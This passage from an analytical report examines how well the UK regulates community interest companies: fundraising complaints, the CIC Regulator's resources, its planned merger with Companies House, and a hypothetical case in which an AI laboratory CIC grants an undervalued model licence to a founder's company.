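The Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charitable fundraising, received 73 complaints about CICs in the year to August 2025. The CIC Regulator received half as many complaints on all subjects in its own reporting year, and recorded none about fundraising. CICs accounted for 18% of the complaints within the Fundraising Regulator's remit, up from 12% the year before. Most concerned the behaviour of fundraisers, pressure to donate, missing licences or misleading claims.

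About 15% of the complaints concerned two organisations, Inside Success and We R Blighty, and the Fundraising Regulator says that the vast majority of CICs do fantastic work. The complaints therefore do not show that misconduct is common among CICs, but they suggest that the CIC Regulator's low total is a poor measure of public concern. People who have a bad experience with a fundraiser may never have heard of the CIC Regulator, or may think they are dealing with a charity.

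Courts have dealt with some of the worst cases. Inside Success Union was fined for unlicensed street collections, and We R Blighty's directors pleaded guilty to collecting money without the required licences. Both cases concerned street collection law, which applies to collectors of any legal form.

In August 2026 the Fundraising Regulator found that two more companies, Atoma Union CIC and Youth Works Union CIC, had collected money without the correct licences and put undue pressure on the public. Civil Society's *Code breaches found at two CICs over licenses and fundraiser behaviour* (2026) reports that the Fundraising Regulator tried several times to contact the director of both companies and got no reply. It has no legal power to compel one, while the CIC Regulator has that power but says it rarely has occasion to use it.

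Pride in London, the CIC that runs the capital's annual Pride event, dismissed its chief executive in April 2026, while its leaders faced questions about governance, finance and workplace culture. The following month, the Fundraising Regulator confirmed that it was investigating Homeless in Need UK CIC after a news report about the company's collections. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The CIC Regulator may also have made enquiries about either company, but outsiders would not know because of its confidentiality policy.

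All these concerns came to light because members of the public, council officials, staff or journalists could see that something might be wrong, such as an unlicensed collector standing in a high street. A cheap licence for an AI model would be harder to spot, because it is a private contract and very few people could tell from reading it that the price was too low.

### How much supervision CICs need

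Some critics of the current system want the form to succeed. Peter Holbrook, chief executive of Social Enterprise UK, told Preston that investment in oversight had not kept pace with the growth in CICs and seemed to have shrunk. In cash terms, the office's spending actually rose by 43%, from £266,801 in 2020–21 to £380,212 four years later. But the register grew by 55% over the same period, so Holbrook is right that spending has not kept pace, especially after inflation. David Dawes, a former board member of the same organisation, once said that the Regulator had "misinterpreted light-touch as not getting involved at all".

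The Fundraising Regulator's chief executive, Gerald Oppenheim, also wants stronger regulation. He argues that a small minority of CICs take advantage of the looser rules, which damages public trust and harms charities. The Fundraising Regulator's chair, Lord Harris, has told Parliament that the words "community interest company" make an organisation sound like a charity.

The usual defence of light supervision is that CICs do not receive a charity's tax reliefs, such as Gift Aid, so taxpayers have less reason to pay for monitoring them. Most CICs are also small, and a £50,000 investigation would make little sense for a company with £5,000 in the bank. Founders often choose the form because it is easier to run than a charity. The police, the Insolvency Service and the courts can still deal with fraud.

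These are good arguments for leaving repair cafés alone, but they are much weaker for a company with valuable assets. The asset lock is a promise to donors, staff and investors who accepted less than they could have had elsewhere, and its value depends on someone being willing to enforce it. If the laboratory's researchers gave up £130m in share gains because they believed the technology would stay locked, a director who took it would harm them even though the company had received no Gift Aid.

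The Act allows the Regulator to treat the two kinds of company differently. It requires the Regulator to use resources efficiently and consider the likely impact of each decision, which would justify spending far more time on a £2bn laboratory than on a swimming group. The Regulator could, for example, read the accounts of the hundred largest CICs every year and ask about deals with directors, which would take an accountant a few weeks. No published evidence suggests that the Regulator does this.

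### The merger with Companies House

In March 2025 the government announced it would merge the Regulator's office into Companies House, as part of a plan to reduce the number of regulators and help the economy grow. Martin (2025), in *Proposal to merge Community Interest Companies regulator with Companies House*, described the office as the latest target of efforts to cut the cost of regulation. In May an MP asked how much the merger would save. Madders (2025), a business minister, replied in *Companies House* that the Regulator "plays a crucial role in maintaining the CIC model".

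McDougall (2025), in *Regulation Action Plan*, told Parliament that the government had published a progress update on the wider plan in October 2025. The merger was evidently not complete by then, because the business secretary appointed King as the next Regulator a few months later. The Regulator had described the position in 2025 as "business as usual", and Preston wrote in May 2026 that there was still little information about what the merger would involve.

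The version of the 2004 Act up to date to 31 August 2026 still requires the business secretary to appoint a Regulator, and there is no sign of a later law abolishing the post. The merger therefore still seems to be only a plan as of late 2026. Companies House already supplies the Regulator's staff, building and chief executive, so a formal merger might change less than it sounds.

A merger would change who makes the decisions. Ministers would have to give the Regulator's powers to someone else, most obviously the registrar of companies, and decide whether to keep the Appeal Officer. Preston thinks a merger is unlikely to make regulation more robust. It could help if it gave CIC staff better access to Companies House's investigators and data. But CICs make up fewer than one in a hundred of the companies on the register, and they could easily become a low priority in a larger organisation.

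If founders register a laboratory now, the person enforcing its asset lock in ten years may have a different title and other priorities. The lock is in the Regulations and the company's articles, so it would survive the merger unless ministers also changed those rules.

### A cheap licence for a founder's company

Suppose one of the example laboratory's founders sits on its board of five and also owns a software company. In January the laboratory grants that company an exclusive licence to its best model for £60m. The directors have a cautious forecast that supports this price, but an impartial expert would have valued the licence at £200m. The laboratory has lost £140m and breached the asset lock.

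The founder must declare an interest and would normally not vote, so the other four directors decide. The members probably have to approve the deal too, because the buyer is connected with a director. But the founder can normally vote as a member, so the deal will pass if the founder and close colleagues hold most of the votes.

| Who might notice | What they would see | Could they judge the price? | What they could do |
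|---|---|---|---|
| The other directors | The contract and the forecast | Yes, if they asked for a second valuation | Refuse to sign |
| Outside investors | The request for members' approval | Only with expert help | Vote against; ask a court for permission to sue |
| Researchers | How well the model performs | Partly; they know the technology better than the market | Complain to the board or the Regulator |
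| The auditor | The contract, the payment and the founder's interest | With a specialist valuer | Question the directors; comment in the audit report |
| The Regulator | A CIC report that need not mention the licence | Not without an outside expert | Investigate, freeze property, replace directors, sue |
| The public | A note in the accounts, up to 21 months later | Hardly ever | Complain |

Outside investors may be the most determined to scrutinise a CIC because they have money at stake, even though the dividend cap limits what they can take out. If the £140m would have become distributable profit, they could have received up to £49m of it (ignoring tax), which is enough to pay for a good lawyer and a valuer. A laboratory limited by guarantee would have no such investors. Its members would lose nothing personally, so they would have to care enough about its purpose to pay for a challenge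 themselves.

The researchers are most likely to notice first. Suppose one of them finds an internal forecast of £200m and sends it to the Regulator in March. The complaint fits the policy well because it includes evidence and is about a serious breach of the asset lock. Judging by past cases, the Regulator would probably first ask the company for an explanation. The directors would answer with the £60m forecast and say that reasonable people can disagree about the value of a new model.

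To get further, the Regulator would need to open a formal investigation and hire someone to value the licence. The investigator could demand the board papers, the directors' emails and the founder's own business plan. The directors would have a lot to explain if the founder's company had told its bank that the licence was worth £250m.

The Regulator could meanwhile forbid the laboratory to hand over new versions of the model, and suspend the founder from the board after 14 days' notice. Neither step would recover the version the founder's company already had. To recover it, someone would have to sue the directors for breach of duty and ask the court to cancel the licence. The law that protects innocent buyers would be little help to the founder's company, because it gives less protection to buyers connected to a director.

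Suing under section 44 would be expensive for such a small office. A long trial over the value of an AI model could easily cost several times the £380,212 the office spent in 2024–25, and the Regulator would also have to cover the laboratory's legal costs. The department could provide more money, but the Regulator would have to ask for it.

Appointing a manager might be cheaper. If the Regulator gave the manager the directors' power to bring claims, the laboratory could sue the founder with its own money, spending perhaps £5m to recover £140m. The Regulator is not known to have used a manager in this way, so the first attempt would probably lead to an appeal.

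Even a successful claim could take two years, during which the founder's company might be the only business selling the model. The founders could have reduced that risk by writing articles that required the laboratory to publish any deal with a director 30 days before signing it, giving investors and researchers time to object. The articles could also have given an independent member the right to see the valuation and a fixed sum each year for its own lawyers and experts.
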